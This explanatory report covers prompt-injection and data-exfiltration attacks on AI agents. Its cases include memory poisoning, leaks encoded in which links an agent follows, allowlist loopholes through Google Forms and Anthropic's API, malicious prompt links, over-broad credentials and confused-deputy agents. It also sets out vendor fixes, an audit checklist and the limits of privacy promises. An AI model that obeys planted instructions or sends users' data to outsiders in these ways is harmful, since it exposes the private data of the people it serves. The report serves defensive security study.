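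Anthropic had independently chosen a rule much like OpenAI's. Its page-fetching tool for Claude, released in September 2025, didn't let the model construct addresses. It could open only those that had already appeared in the conversation, for instance in the user's messages, in search results or on pages it had fetched earlier. Anthropic warned that some risk remained. Willison welcomed the rule at the time because ordinary software enforced it, so an attacker couldn't persuade the model to break it.

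Ayush Paul's attack on Claude's memories of past conversations, described earlier, worked because Claude's fetching tool could follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a website whose pages listed links by letter. Each link led to a page with another set of links, so Claude could spell out the user's name by following them. Willison (2026) explains in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that the tool's rules would have blocked Claude from adding the data to an address. They allowed Paul's method because every address was a link on a page Claude had just read. The site showed these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude's fetching tool, so a person checking it would have had trouble finding the attack.

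Anthropic said it had already found the weakness internally, and paid Paul no reward. By July 2026, it had fixed the weakness by stopping the tool from following links on the pages it fetches. This makes the tool less useful, since Claude can no longer click through a site. Claude's choice of which search result to open could still reveal information in principle, but an attacker would first have to get their own pages into those results.

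### How much information a choice can carry

ZombieAgent and Paul's attack rely on the same principle. Even if every permitted request is harmless in itself, the server learns which one the agent made, and if private data determined the choice, the server learns something about the data. When the options are equally likely, the amount is:

information in bits = log₂(number of options)

One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A single choice among 32 addresses carries five bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. That is enough to encode any letter of the English alphabet, with six addresses left over for a space and some punctuation.

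Four successive requests, each to one of 32 addresses, can distinguish 32⁴ = 1,048,576 cases, or 20 bits. A six-digit login code has 1,000,000 possible values, so an agent could leak a whole code in four requests without putting any of its digits in an address.

The rules against altering web addresses were still useful. Before OpenAI introduced its rule, one request could carry a person's name and home address together. Afterwards each request carried about one character, so stealing a 2,000-character email would take about 2,000 requests, which a limit on page visits would easily prevent. Such a limit does little to protect short secrets, because a password may take a dozen requests, and one request is enough to reveal whether a company plans to accept a takeover offer.

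The server can also learn from which links the agent ignores and the order in which it makes requests. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes several ways for a website to work out which of four tasks a visiting agent is doing, which takes two bits. The site can offer one link for each task and see which one the agent follows. Or it can offer an optional link in each of two rounds, counting a followed link as 1 and an ignored link as 0. It can also use the order of requests, since an agent can fetch three items in six different orders, more than enough to distinguish four tasks.

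In the version with one link for each task, the agent chooses the page most relevant to its work. That choice can reveal what it is working on even if the model resists every planted instruction. The leak is small, but for a lawyer's or doctor's agent, the subject of the research may be confidential.

A filter that checks each request separately for a complete secret will miss one that is split across several requests. *Silent Egress* (2026) tests attacks that send a secret as four fragments in separate requests. If the secret is instead encoded in which fixed addresses the agent chooses to contact, no request contains even a fragment of it. A complete remedy has to stop the agent from contacting servers that an attacker can watch, or stop private data from affecting which requests the agent makes.

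### Attacks that stay in memory

Many agents save notes about their user, such as a job title or a preferred writing style, and the software adds these notes to the context of later conversations. An attacker who gets an instruction into the notes once can therefore keep stealing data. Greshake and colleagues showed this with their mock assistant in 2023, and researchers have since repeated it in commercial products. In the Windsurf case, a planted memory caused the editor's agent to keep leaking data through an image. Embrace The Red points out that users may not know where to find the stored memories, which take several clicks to reach.

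When Radware tested ChatGPT's memory as part of ZombieAgent, OpenAI had already anticipated this kind of attack. After ChatGPT used a connector (a link to an outside service such as Gmail) in a chat, it couldn't use its memory there, so attackers couldn't use a hostile email to change its memory directly. ChatGPT also couldn't open an attacker's web address that was stored in memory.

Radware found that the first restriction worked in only one direction, because ChatGPT could still read its memory and then use a connector. The attacker could also write to memory through a file. If the user shared the file with ChatGPT once, ChatGPT stored two standing rules. One was to read a particular email from the attacker and carry out its instructions whenever the user sent a message. The other was to save any sensitive information the user shared. The web addresses were in the email rather than the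 rules, so the second restriction didn't apply.

From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each message, even in a new chat. For this version to work, the victim only had to share the file, and people often share files with chatbots. Radware also used the method to alter a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. That attack didn't need a channel for sending data out.

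False information can be harder to keep out of an agent's memory than commands. Anthropic's instructions for Claude's memory tool forbid saving commands word for word, and Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* reports that reasoning models have become harder to infect with lasting instructions. Its author instead tried to plant false information about the user in Claude Opus 4.7's memory and succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. In all ten, the model either suspected prompt injection or questioned whether it should store the information. Ten attempts are too few for a reliable rate, but the result is consistent with Dong and colleagues' finding that models can notice an attack and still go along with it.

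Persistence also makes it harder to recover from an attack. Deleting the original file or starting a new chat leaves the stored memory in place, so the user has to find and remove the false entry, which the agent may have saved months earlier.

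## What makes an agent application easy to attack?

An application is easy to attack when a model that obeys planted text can read private data and send it somewhere an outsider can collect it. This depends on the application's design, so the same model can be fairly safe in one product and leak files in another.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that, on a standard test of prompt injection, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts and in 5% to 6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts. The security company PromptArmor had much more success against Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office tasks. In PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the attack worked in all five trials when Cowork chose automatically between Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also worked when the researchers selected Opus 4.7, which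 searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents.

Cowork's design helped the attacker, although five trials of one handmade attack are not comparable with a benchmark average. The planted text was five lines of an 81-line "skill", a file of instructions that a user installs to teach the agent a task. Agents are meant to follow their skills, so little distinguished those lines from legitimate instructions. Once the model followed them, no other software stopped the files from being sent out.

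The data an agent can reach also matters. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes similar faults that let two products from one company leak data through an image address. The agent in Grammarly's document editor appeared to process only the open document and the user's questions, so it would seldom handle private data and untrusted text together. The other product, Superhuman Go, could read web pages and search the user's connected accounts. When a user asked it about a page of customer reviews, text planted in the page led it to leak financial figures from the user's email.

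Anthropic runs its models in three products with different limits, so a misled model can do different amounts of damage in each. The Claude chat product runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, away from the user's files. Claude Code, a coding agent, works on the developer's computer. Claude Cowork, for general office work, runs its code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the real one) and can see only the folders the user has chosen.

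### Allowlists that include a destination outsiders can use

An allowlist is a list of the only destinations that software may contact. Developers use allowlists to stop a misled agent from contacting an attacker's server, but one unsafe entry can defeat this protection.

Superhuman's email application loaded images only from listed sites, including Google's document site. Google Forms uses the same domain, and anyone can create a form there. Requesting a form's web address with an answer written into it submits that answer. PromptArmor sent a user an email containing planted instructions, and the attack worked even if the user never opened the email. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, the assistant wrote the contents of other emails into a form address and presented it as an image. When the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the emails to the researchers' form.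 A single answer could leak the full text of several sensitive emails, or parts of more than 40.

Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features and then patched them. Removing Google's site from the list would not have been enough, because the assistant could also open any web address while searching the web. In April 2026, three months after this case became public, PromptArmor found that the Google Forms method also worked on Codex, a coding agent that OpenAI had extended to office tasks. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* reports that OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

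A trusted domain can become unsafe when it changes owners. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, which companies use to build agents that work with their customer records. The security company Noma disclosed the attack in September 2025. The attacker filled in a public web form meant for potential customers. When an employee asked the agent to process the submission, the agent collected other customers' email addresses and put them in an image address.

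Salesforce restricted where images could come from, but had let the registration of one trusted domain expire. Willison notes that the researchers registered the domain and received the data there. Salesforce then took back the domain and began checking agents' output against a list of trusted addresses. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that these fixes were in place by 8 September 2025.

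The fixes addressed where data could go, but the agent could still follow malicious instructions entered in a form. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a later attack that also began with a public Agentforce form but emailed the customer data out. Microsoft's Copilot had a similar flaw, in which text entered in a SharePoint form could make connected actions email customer data to an attacker. Both companies patched their products.

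A vendor's own service can also be unsafe to include on a list of allowed sites. In October 2025, Johann Rehberger of Embrace The Red examined the short list of sites that Claude's code-running environment could contact by default. It included Anthropic's API, which other software uses to access Anthropic's models and store files. His *Claude Pirate* describes how an attacker could plant text containing the key to their Anthropic account, so that Claude uploaded the user's data there. Each upload could hold up to 30 megabytes.

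Anthropic released Claude Cowork in January 2026 with the same weakness. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed Cowork uploading a loan estimate containing partial social security numbers to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork's virtual machine blocked almost all outside sites but had to allow Anthropic's API, because Cowork couldn't work without it.

Anthropic concluded that it had been wrong to treat its allowlist as just a filter on destinations, because allowing a domain also allows everything that software can do there, including uploading files to a stranger's account. To fix this, Anthropic added a proxy, a program that intercepts outgoing traffic. The proxy lets a request through to the API only if it carries the temporary token issued to that Cowork session. It has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish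 a Cowork request from any other customer's. In October, Rehberger had similarly suggested letting Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* examines Google's code editor with a built-in agent. It reports that the default list of sites the agent's browser could open included webhook.site, where anyone can create a web address and read every request sent to it. PromptArmor hid instructions in one-point type in an online programming guide. When a user asked the agent to follow the guide, it collected code and passwords and sent them out by opening a webhook.site address. The immediate fix is to remove webhook.site from the list, but PromptArmor found three other ways to get data out that did not use Antigravity's browser tools.

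### Actions wrongly assumed to be harmless

Copilot Cowork normally asked for approval before sending a message, but not when the message was to its own user. As described earlier, opening such a message could leak download links for the user's files. Users had no setting to require approval for these messages.

The exception was based only on who would receive the message and didn't account for what would happen when the user opened it. PromptArmor notes that users couldn't see the malicious contents in Cowork's record of its actions, even after expanding the details. Users could also schedule tasks, such as a weekly review of their work, and these would repeat the attack with nobody watching.

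PromptArmor attributes the leak to how several systems work together, since each feature is reasonable by itself. It suggests that administrators block downloads from SharePoint, which would stop the agent from getting the links. But users could then view the affected files only in a browser, without printing them or opening them in Word or Excel. Microsoft could avoid these restrictions by blocking outside images in messages the agent writes.

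An agent's web search tool can also send data out. In September 2025, the day after Notion released agents in version 3.0 of its workplace application, Abi Raghuram reported an attack that used hidden white text in a PDF. According to Willison, the text led the agent to collect the names and revenue figures of a company's clients, add them to a web address, and give the address to its search tool. The tool accepted addresses as well as search terms, so the query sent the data to the attacker's server.

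Willison suggested that Notion stop its search tool from accepting URLs. This would block the reported method of leaking data, but Notion's agents could also connect to services such as Gmail and GitHub, which might provide other methods.

A search changes nothing and a message to oneself changes very little, but either can leak private data to an attacker who can observe the action or its effects. Developers often classify actions by whether they change anything, which helps prevent accidental damage. To prevent theft, they also need to ask who can observe each action and follow its effects through any other software that displays or processes the result.

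### Links that carry a prompt into a signed-in session

Many AI products accept a prompt in the web address, so a link can open the product with a question already filled in. Anyone can write such a link. If the product runs the prompt as soon as the page loads, clicking the link sends a stranger's instructions to an assistant that is already signed in to the user's account. The link leads to the genuine website, so the usual advice to check the address doesn't help.

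These attacks also exploit the model's training to trust its user. The stranger's text arrives as a user message, without the cues that might mark an email or web page as untrusted. Anthropic saw a similar problem in an internal exercise in February 2026, when a researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server, and Claude completed it in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access could have stopped the theft, because a classifier has nothing unusual to detect when the user supplies the instruction.

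*Reprompt* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant, that uses a prompt contained in a link. The prompt instructed Copilot to contact the attacker's server, and each reply from the server contained the next instruction, so someone inspecting the link couldn't tell what data the attacker would eventually request. In the demonstration, the prompt in the link requested only the user's name, and the server's replies then requested details such as their location and a summary of their last conversation. The theft could continue after the user closed the chat.

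Microsoft patched Reprompt in January 2026, and Varonis said the business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, was not affected. A few months later, Varonis found that the business version's search page also treated text in a link as instructions. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) reports that one click could expose email subjects, security codes, meeting details and company files. Microsoft rated this flaw critical and patched it.

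Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another link attack on Copilot Personal, patched in August. An ordinary link only filled in the prompt, and the user had to press Enter to run it. The researchers repeatedly asked Copilot why a link couldn't run a prompt automatically, and one of its answers included an undocumented setting that was supposedly disabled. When they added the setting to a link, the prompt ran automatically. In one test with a connected Gmail account, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password.

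The assistant built into Perplexity's Comet browser had the same basic fault. LayerX, the security company that found it in August 2025, says the attack, which it named CometJacking, could harvest emails, calendars and any other data the user had connected.

Varonis advises vendors to treat text from a link as untrusted throughout the resulting task. Requiring the user to press Enter before the prompt runs helps, but people may not read a long prompt first. A vendor could also start these sessions without access to the user's mail, files or memories, and grant access only when the user asks for something that needs it.

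### Credentials broader than the task

An agent's credentials limit what an attacker can steal through it. Developers often give an agent a single broad credential because setting up a separate one for each task takes more work. The danger is greatest when the tool that gives the agent access to private data also returns text written by strangers.

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a prompt injection attack using GitHub's official connector for agents. The user's credential gave the agent access to both public and private repositories (collections of project files). Anyone can report a problem on a public repository, so the attacker planted instructions in a report. The user asked the agent to review the reports, which required access only to the public repository. The agent also read the user's private repositories and put details from them in a proposed change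 to the public one, where anyone could read them. Invariant attributed the problem to the system's design, not a bug in GitHub's code, and recommended restricting the agent to one repository per session.

General Analysis, another security company, reported a similar attack that summer on an agent connected to Supabase, a database service. A customer submitted a support ticket with planted instructions. When a developer asked a coding agent to look through recent tickets, it read a table of secret access tokens and copied them into the customer's ticket. The database had rules that kept support staff out of that table, but the agent used an administrator credential that bypassed them.

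Supabase offered a read-only mode that would have stopped the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket, but not from reading them. An agent with a web tool could still have sent them elsewhere. A credential without access to the secret table would have protected the tokens whatever other tools the agent had.

Automatic processing can hide that a stranger wrote the text an agent reads. Willison describes Zenity Labs' demonstration of an attack on companies that turn customer emails into tickets in Jira, a program for tracking work. When a developer asks the Cursor code editor to handle such a ticket, the editor reads a stranger's email that looks like internal work. In the demonstration, the editor's agent searched the developer's code for an access token and sent the token to an outside website.

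PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP* reports the same problem in a sales agent that PromptArmor built with OpenAI's no-code tool. The agent read form submissions from potential customers, had access to Salesforce records, and could send email. A planted submission made it email other customers' data to the attacker. The agent needed only the submitter's own record to write a personalised reply.

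Willison recommends that any credentials visible to coding agents be for test accounts with strict spending limits. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic keeps the user's main credentials outside the virtual machine and gives each session a temporary token with fewer permissions, which it can cancel separately. The agent can't leak the main credentials because it never receives them, but it can still misuse the token's permissions, so the token must be limited in scope as well as temporary.

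### Agents that pass requests to more privileged agents

Limiting an agent's permissions protects less if the agent can ask a more powerful agent to act for it. The more powerful agent then becomes a confused deputy, using its own authority to carry out an outsider's request.

In November 2025, the security company AppOmni described this fault in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage internal requests. By default, ServiceNow's agents could find one another and assign each other tasks. An employee with few permissions could plant instructions in a ticket and wait for a more senior colleague to have an agent process it. That agent could then have other agents copy or change restricted records. The agents used the permissions of the person who had started the task, so the attack was most powerful when that person was an administrator.

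ServiceNow said the agents were working as intended and clarified its documentation. AppOmni advised customers to require supervision for powerful agents and to put agents in separate teams, so that an agent meant for simple tasks couldn't call one with wide access.

The OMNI-LEAK experiments, published in 2026, tested a similar arrangement with access controls in place. A central agent divided the user's request among specialised agents, including one that queried a database and one that sent messages. The attacker planted instructions in data that the database agent would read. When a user with access to private records asked a question, the database agent retrieved those records and the messaging agent sent them to the attacker. The access controls didn't prevent this because the user was allowed to see the data. Models with and without step-by-step reasoning were vulnerable, even when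 the attacker didn't know the details of the system.

Dividing work between agents can also improve security. Anthropic points out that one agent can read untrusted content and return only structured facts to the main agent, which never sees the original text. But developers may trust the first agent's output more than an ordinary tool result because it came from their own system. An attacker who controls that agent can then influence the main agent more than they could through a web page. Developers therefore need to treat the output as untrusted if any of it came from an outsider.

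### Checks in the wrong place

Some applications have a suitable check but run it at the wrong time or on only one of several routes. In Reprompt, Copilot removed sensitive information from the first web request but not from later ones. When Varonis had Copilot make the same request twice, Copilot removed a test phrase the first time but sent it the second time. Varonis suspected that Microsoft had limited the check to improve performance. The remedy is to check every request.

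In SearchLeak, Microsoft converted images in Copilot's answers into harmless text, but only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, so by then it had already requested the image. That request went to Bing, which was on the image allowlist. Bing then contacted the attacker's server itself, as in ReLeak. Taler recommends removing dangerous content before the browser displays any of it.

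Programmers often keep passwords in files that they exclude from a project's shared history. By default, Antigravity's agent wasn't supposed to open these files, but PromptArmor found that the setting restricted only the file-reading tool and not the command line. When the agent couldn't open the password file with the first tool, it printed the contents with a command. A rule enforced by the operating system would have applied to both tools.

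A fault in Claude Code let attackers run commands without misleading a model. Claude Code asked users whether they trusted a project folder, but it read the project's settings before they answered. An attacker could put a command in a shared project's settings file, and Claude Code would run it at startup. Anthropic received three reports of code running before the user consented, and fixed the problem by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the settings.

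Anthropic says that the established isolation software in its products has been reliable, while the parts it built itself have failed. This is one company's experience, but it suggests that reviewers should focus on the custom code that connects a model to its tools. Many attackers have already tested the standard components, but few have examined a new proxy or approval rule.

### How vendors responded

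Given similar reports, some vendors fixed the fault within days, while others considered it a known limitation or the user's responsibility.

| Product and fault | Vendor's response |
|---|---|
| Superhuman, email sent to Google Forms | Acknowledged the report the same day, disabled the features after the weekend and released the first patch a day later |
| Codex, email sent to Google Forms | Validated the report after 23 days and fixed the flaw |
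| Claude, files uploaded to another account | Closed the report as out of scope within an hour, then accepted five days later that this was a mistake |
| Copilot Personal, CoSnitch | Released patches about eight months after the report |
| Comet, CometJacking | Saw "no security impact" and marked the reports "not applicable" |
| Cursor, tokens stolen through Jira | Called it "a known issue" and advised users to review their connectors |
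| Antigravity, data theft through the browser agent | Listed it among "known issues" that earn no reward, while working on a fix |
| ServiceNow, agents enlisting other agents | Said the agents worked as intended and clarified the documentation |

PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* reports Perplexity's response to CometJacking, citing the researchers' account. Willison also describes a separate report of Antigravity leaking data through images, which Google classified as intended behaviour.

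A vendor can fix a flaw quickly but incompletely. A post from the Cloud Security Alliance describes a zero-click attack on an agent that researchers had built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Microsoft rated the flaw as critical and fixed it within two months. The researchers' tests suggested that the fix mainly added a filter that recognised their attack. Such a filter may not stop an attack that is worded differently. Anthropic's proxy for Claude Cowork is a more reliable fix because it rejects the attacker's account key however the planted text is written.

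When a vendor calls a fault a known risk, researchers may also disclose it differently. They usually tell the vendor privately and wait for a fix before publishing. PromptArmor skipped this step for Antigravity because Google had said it already knew of such risks. PromptArmor also published its attack on Claude Cowork to warn users, because Anthropic had acknowledged the underlying weakness but not fixed it.

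### Should customers bear the risk?

The best argument for leaving some of these risks to customers is that a company knows which of its records are confidential, who can write to its ticket system and which connectors its staff need, and the vendor doesn't. This makes Cursor's reply about Jira partly reasonable, since the customer had connected the editor to a system that accepts emails from outsiders.

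Stricter defaults also make products less useful. OpenAI offers a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT that limits outgoing requests, but the company's head of security, Dane Stuckey, says the mode reduces functionality and is meant for people at elevated risk. A programmer working on public code may reasonably prefer an agent with fewer restrictions.

But customers can manage a risk only if they can see it and act on it. Salesforce's customers had no practical reason to suspect that a domain Salesforce trusted had expired. Copilot Cowork's users couldn't require approval for messages to themselves. Even someone who understood prompt injection perfectly would have had trouble avoiding these faults.

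Users often can't realistically follow the warnings that vendors give them. Anthropic advised Cowork users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. Willison thought this was unfair to people who aren't programmers, and PromptArmor agreed. PromptArmor also pointed out that Anthropic told users to avoid giving Cowork access to sensitive files while encouraging them to use it to organise their desktops. Google's warning about Antigravity had a similar problem, because one of the product's main features lets users run several agents in the background without watching them.

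Anthropic has since argued that protection should depend on how well the user can supervise the agent. A programmer may be able to judge a command before Claude Code runs it, but an office worker shouldn't have to. Anthropic recommends a fixed, always-on boundary where approval requires expertise the typical user lacks.

Responsibility for each risk should fall to whoever can remove it. Vendors control default allowlists, approval rules and how their products handle links, so they should treat faults in these as security flaws. Customers control which accounts they connect and how much access they grant. Some faults involve both. In the Jira case, the customer let strangers' text into the ticket system, but Cursor's maker could have limited where its agent could send a token.

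### Questions for an audit

A developer can check an integration with these questions before connecting it to private data, and again whenever its tools, permissions or allowed destinations change:

1. Who can write the text that this tool returns? Trace it back to its original author, including through forms, forwarded emails and automatically created tickets.
2. What is the most sensitive item the agent could read during this task, and does the task require it?
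3. Could a stranger receive data at any allowed destination, for example by opening an account, creating a form or registering an expired domain?
4. Which actions run without approval, and who can observe their effects, including when another program opens the result?
5. Can a link start a task in a signed-in session, and what can that task access?
6. Can this agent call another with more permissions, and whose authority does the second agent use?
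7. Does each check apply to every request and every tool that can do the same thing, and does it run before any data leaves?
8. If the model followed an attacker's instructions completely, which piece of ordinary software would stop the data from getting out?

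## Why do privacy promises not stop prompt injection?

Most privacy promises limit what the provider, its staff or an intruder can do with a user's data. A misled agent doesn't need the access these promises restrict, because the user has already allowed it to read the data. A provider can therefore keep its promises while the agent sends the data to a stranger.

### Whom each promise protects against

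Vendors of AI assistants commonly make six promises, and each addresses a real threat.

| Promise | Whom it protects against | Why a misled agent can still leak the data |
|---|---|---|
| No training on user data | The model's developer, and strangers who might later extract the data from a new model | The agent reads the data during the task, so the model doesn't need to have learned it |
| Encryption | Eavesdroppers, and thieves who steal stored data | The software decrypts the data so that the model can read it |
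| Short or zero retention | Anyone who later gets into the provider's records | The theft happens during the task, and the originals stay in the user's mailbox |
| Security certification | Careless management, such as letting former employees keep their access | Auditors check the company's controls, which may not cover planted text |
| Processing on the user's device | The provider, and anyone who breaks into its servers | The planted email reaches the device, and the device can send data out |
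| Sealed cloud hardware | The data centre's staff, and anyone who takes control of its machines | The approved software runs normally, and the model inside it follows the email |

Encryption protects data only until it reaches someone authorised to read it. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a proposal for running AI models on many independently owned computers, notes that an authorised machine at the end of an encrypted connection can still see the plain text. The inbox assistant needs this access because it can't summarise mail it can't read.

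Certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 show that an outside auditor has examined how a company manages security, but they don't show how a particular model responds to a hostile email. Microsoft went further and hired Casaba Security to test nine versions of Copilot, partly against OWASP's list of risks, which includes prompt injection. Such a test is more relevant than a certificate, but it covers only the attacks the testers try, on the product as it is at the time.

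The most ambitious privacy promise relies on sealed cloud hardware, called a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts a running program's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Before sending data, the user's device requests an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that includes a checksum of the software it is running. If anyone has altered the software, the checksum changes and the device won't connect. A planted email doesn't alter the software, so the checksum stays the same.

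The security company enclaive's *Threat model* assumes that a protected machine will not disclose its own private data, by accident or on purpose. Prompt injection makes that assumption false. Sealed hardware can still help indirectly, because filters and permission rules are software that a dishonest operator could otherwise switch off. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of sealed hardware for agents, lists both a compromised cloud operator and a planted document as threats, and an agent needs protection from each.

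### The inbox assistant with every promise kept

Suppose the company behind the inbox assistant makes all six promises and keeps them. A small model on the user's phone handles easy requests, and a larger one on sealed hardware handles the rest.

The stranger's email arrives over an encrypted connection and stays encrypted in storage. When the user asks for the morning summary, the phone decrypts the email, checks that the data centre is running the approved software, and sends the email with the others to the larger model. The model reads the planted paragraph and makes a tool call to find the latest bank statement, then another to email it to the stranger. The phone carries out both, using the permissions the user has given the assistant. It sends the statement over another encrypted connection, which blocks eavesdroppers but still lets the stranger read it as the recipient.

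The company then deletes its copy of the request. None of its employees has seen the statement and no model has trained on it. Deletion may make the theft harder to investigate, because it removes the record of which email misled the model and what the model did next. Microsoft 365 Copilot, by contrast, lets customers on the standard plan keep audit logs for up to 180 days. Those logs are more private data to protect, but they could help an investigator find out what an agent leaked.

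### What vendors promised and what happened

Before researchers disclosed EchoLeak, Microsoft told Copilot's business customers that it didn't train its foundation models on their data, that it encrypted their content, and that Copilot showed employees only material they already had permission to see. EchoLeak could succeed even if Microsoft kept all these promises, because Copilot read only what the employee could read, and the attack didn't require training a model or breaking encryption.

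Microsoft also said that prompts, retrieved data and answers remained within the "Microsoft 365 service boundary". In Aim's demonstration, data left that boundary and reached the researchers' own server. Microsoft was probably describing where it processes data, since it explained in the next sentence that Copilot uses Microsoft's Azure service and not OpenAI's public one. But a customer could reasonably have taken the statement to mean that the data would stay inside the boundary.

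The same page listed blocking prompt injections among Copilot's protections. But it used "prompt injection" as another name for a jailbreak attack, which it defined as a prompt written by the user. That definition left out attacks like EchoLeak, whose instructions came from an outsider's email, even though this kind of attack is the most likely to steal a customer's data.

Microsoft has since described its defenses more specifically. They include classifiers for indirect prompt injection, user approval for actions such as sending email, and the removal of unnecessary outbound channels. Microsoft also notes that an attacker can reach only the data that the misled user can access. This protects colleagues' files, but it still leaves a lot of data exposed when the user is a chief executive or runs the payroll. Microsoft's *Enterprise data protection* tells customers in a bold opening phrase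 that they are "protected against AI security and copyright risks", but then says only that Microsoft helps to safeguard against them.

Salesforce's AI products come with a set of protections called the Einstein Trust Layer. Its best-known promise is zero retention, meaning the outside companies whose models Salesforce uses agree not to store customers' data or train on it. ForcedLeak, the attack on Agentforce, would have worked whether or not those companies kept the customer records it exposed. The Trust Layer can also replace personal details with placeholders before text reaches an outside model. But it puts the real details back into the model's answer, so an image address in that answer could still leak them.

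Slack AI, an older case, shows how much can depend on the wording of a promise. The product answers employees' questions by searching their company's Slack messages. In April 2024, Slack promised that customer data would never leave its "trust boundary". Another Slack page shortened this to "Customer data never leaves Slack." Slack also promised not to train language models on the data, and to let Slack AI use only what the person asking could already see.

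In August 2024, PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* described how someone with an account in a company's Slack workspace could steal data from a private channel they couldn't open. In the demonstration, a developer had saved an API key, a kind of password for software, in a private channel. The attacker created a public channel with no other members and posted instructions for Slack AI there. Slack AI searched public channels even if the user hadn't joined them, so when the developer asked for the key, it retrieved both messages. Slack AI then replied with a fake error message and a link whose address contained the key. Clicking the link would send the key to the attacker's server. The reply cited only the developer's own message, which made the attack hard to trace.

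PromptArmor complained that a public Slack message could control what happened to a private one. Slack first replied that any member of a workspace can search its public channels by design, which would be a reasonable answer to a complaint about who can read public messages. Slack then released a patch, according to Dark Reading's *Slack Patches AI Bug That Let Attackers Steal Data From Private Channels*. The company described the flaw as a way to "phish users for certain data" in very limited circumstances, and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

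On the day PromptArmor reported the flaw, Slack AI also began to search uploaded files. An attacker might then no longer need an account, because an employee could download a hostile PDF and upload it to Slack. PromptArmor thought this would probably work but had finished its tests before the change.

Slack had kept its promises about training and permissions. Whether it kept its promise that data never "leaves Slack" depends on what that phrase means. Slack's *Privacy Principles* explains that Slack runs the models on its own rented infrastructure, so the companies that made them never get access to customer data. In that sense, the data did not leave. But anyone who clicked the link would have sent a key from Slack to a stranger, and most readers would expect the promise to rule that out. Slack now tells users that their data never leaves "Slack-controlled infrastructure" and mentions guardrails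 against misuse. This wording is more precise about hosting, but the shorter version was still on a Slack marketing page in 2026.

### How Apple treats prompt injection

Apple built Private Cloud Compute to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop, and set five requirements for it. The servers must use personal data only to answer the request and then delete it. Technical means must enforce the guarantees, and staff must have no way to override them, even in an emergency. An attacker must be unable to single out one user without attacking the whole system, and outside researchers must be able to check all this.

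The attackers Apple describes fit these requirements. An administrator might copy user data by mistake while fixing an outage, a ransomware gang might steal an administrator's password, or a sophisticated attacker might tamper with a server in person. All of them need access to data on Apple's servers. Someone who emails the user malicious instructions doesn't need that access, because the user's own device includes the email in the request.

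Apple addresses prompt injection separately from Private Cloud Compute, as a problem for the features that use a model. In *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), a question session at Apple's developer conference, its engineers said that they address prompt injection by constraining what a model may do and treating untrusted content as data. When they discussed Private Cloud Compute, they covered retention, access and verification.

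Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a talk for developers, calls prompt injection "an active research area" and refers to Willison's lethal trifecta. In one example, a user asks for a summary of an email, and planted text makes the model open a malicious web page with the email's contents in the address. This would happen even if Private Cloud Compute worked perfectly. Apple therefore tells developers to list the inputs an outsider could write and the actions that could do harm, and to rely first on ordinary, predictable software checks.

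Crosley reports in *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection* that Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres in June 2026, with the same five requirements. For the most sensitive software, hardware from at least two independent vendors must verify what is running, which guards against a dishonest or compromised supplier. The guarantees stop when an app sends data to another company's model, and Apple tells developers to disclose this to their users.

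### How WhatsApp treats prompt injection

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. Its owner, Meta, therefore can't normally run AI features on them. Meta's workaround, Private Processing, lets a user send messages to sealed hardware, where a model can summarise them or suggest a reply without Meta being able to read them.

Unlike Apple's launch post, Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) names prompt injection as one way for outsiders to attack a system that handles untrusted data. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that Meta last revised in October 2026, says that planted text could allow an attacker to steal a user's messages in some uses. But it says that features built on Private Processing share no data with anyone else, so an injection exposes nothing to outside parties.

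This is the right kind of argument because it depends on the absence of an outbound channel rather than on the model's judgement. If a feature can only show a summary to the user, a misled model can write a false summary but has no direct way to send the messages to an attacker. The argument also requires the app to display the summary safely, since loading an image in it could leak data, as in EchoLeak.

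Meta's claim that Private Processing features don't share data is not true of features that use web search, as the same paper explains a few pages later. If a question needs current information, the model inside the sealed hardware writes a search query from the user's prompt and the relevant conversation. The query goes in plain text to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company.

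Meta has limited this channel. A query can contain at most 100 characters, and the model can send at most five for each prompt, a limit that Meta says is partly meant to reduce the risk of prompt injection. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to the queries, and users can see each query or turn web search off. The limits still allow 500 characters per prompt, enough for a password, an account number or a short private message.

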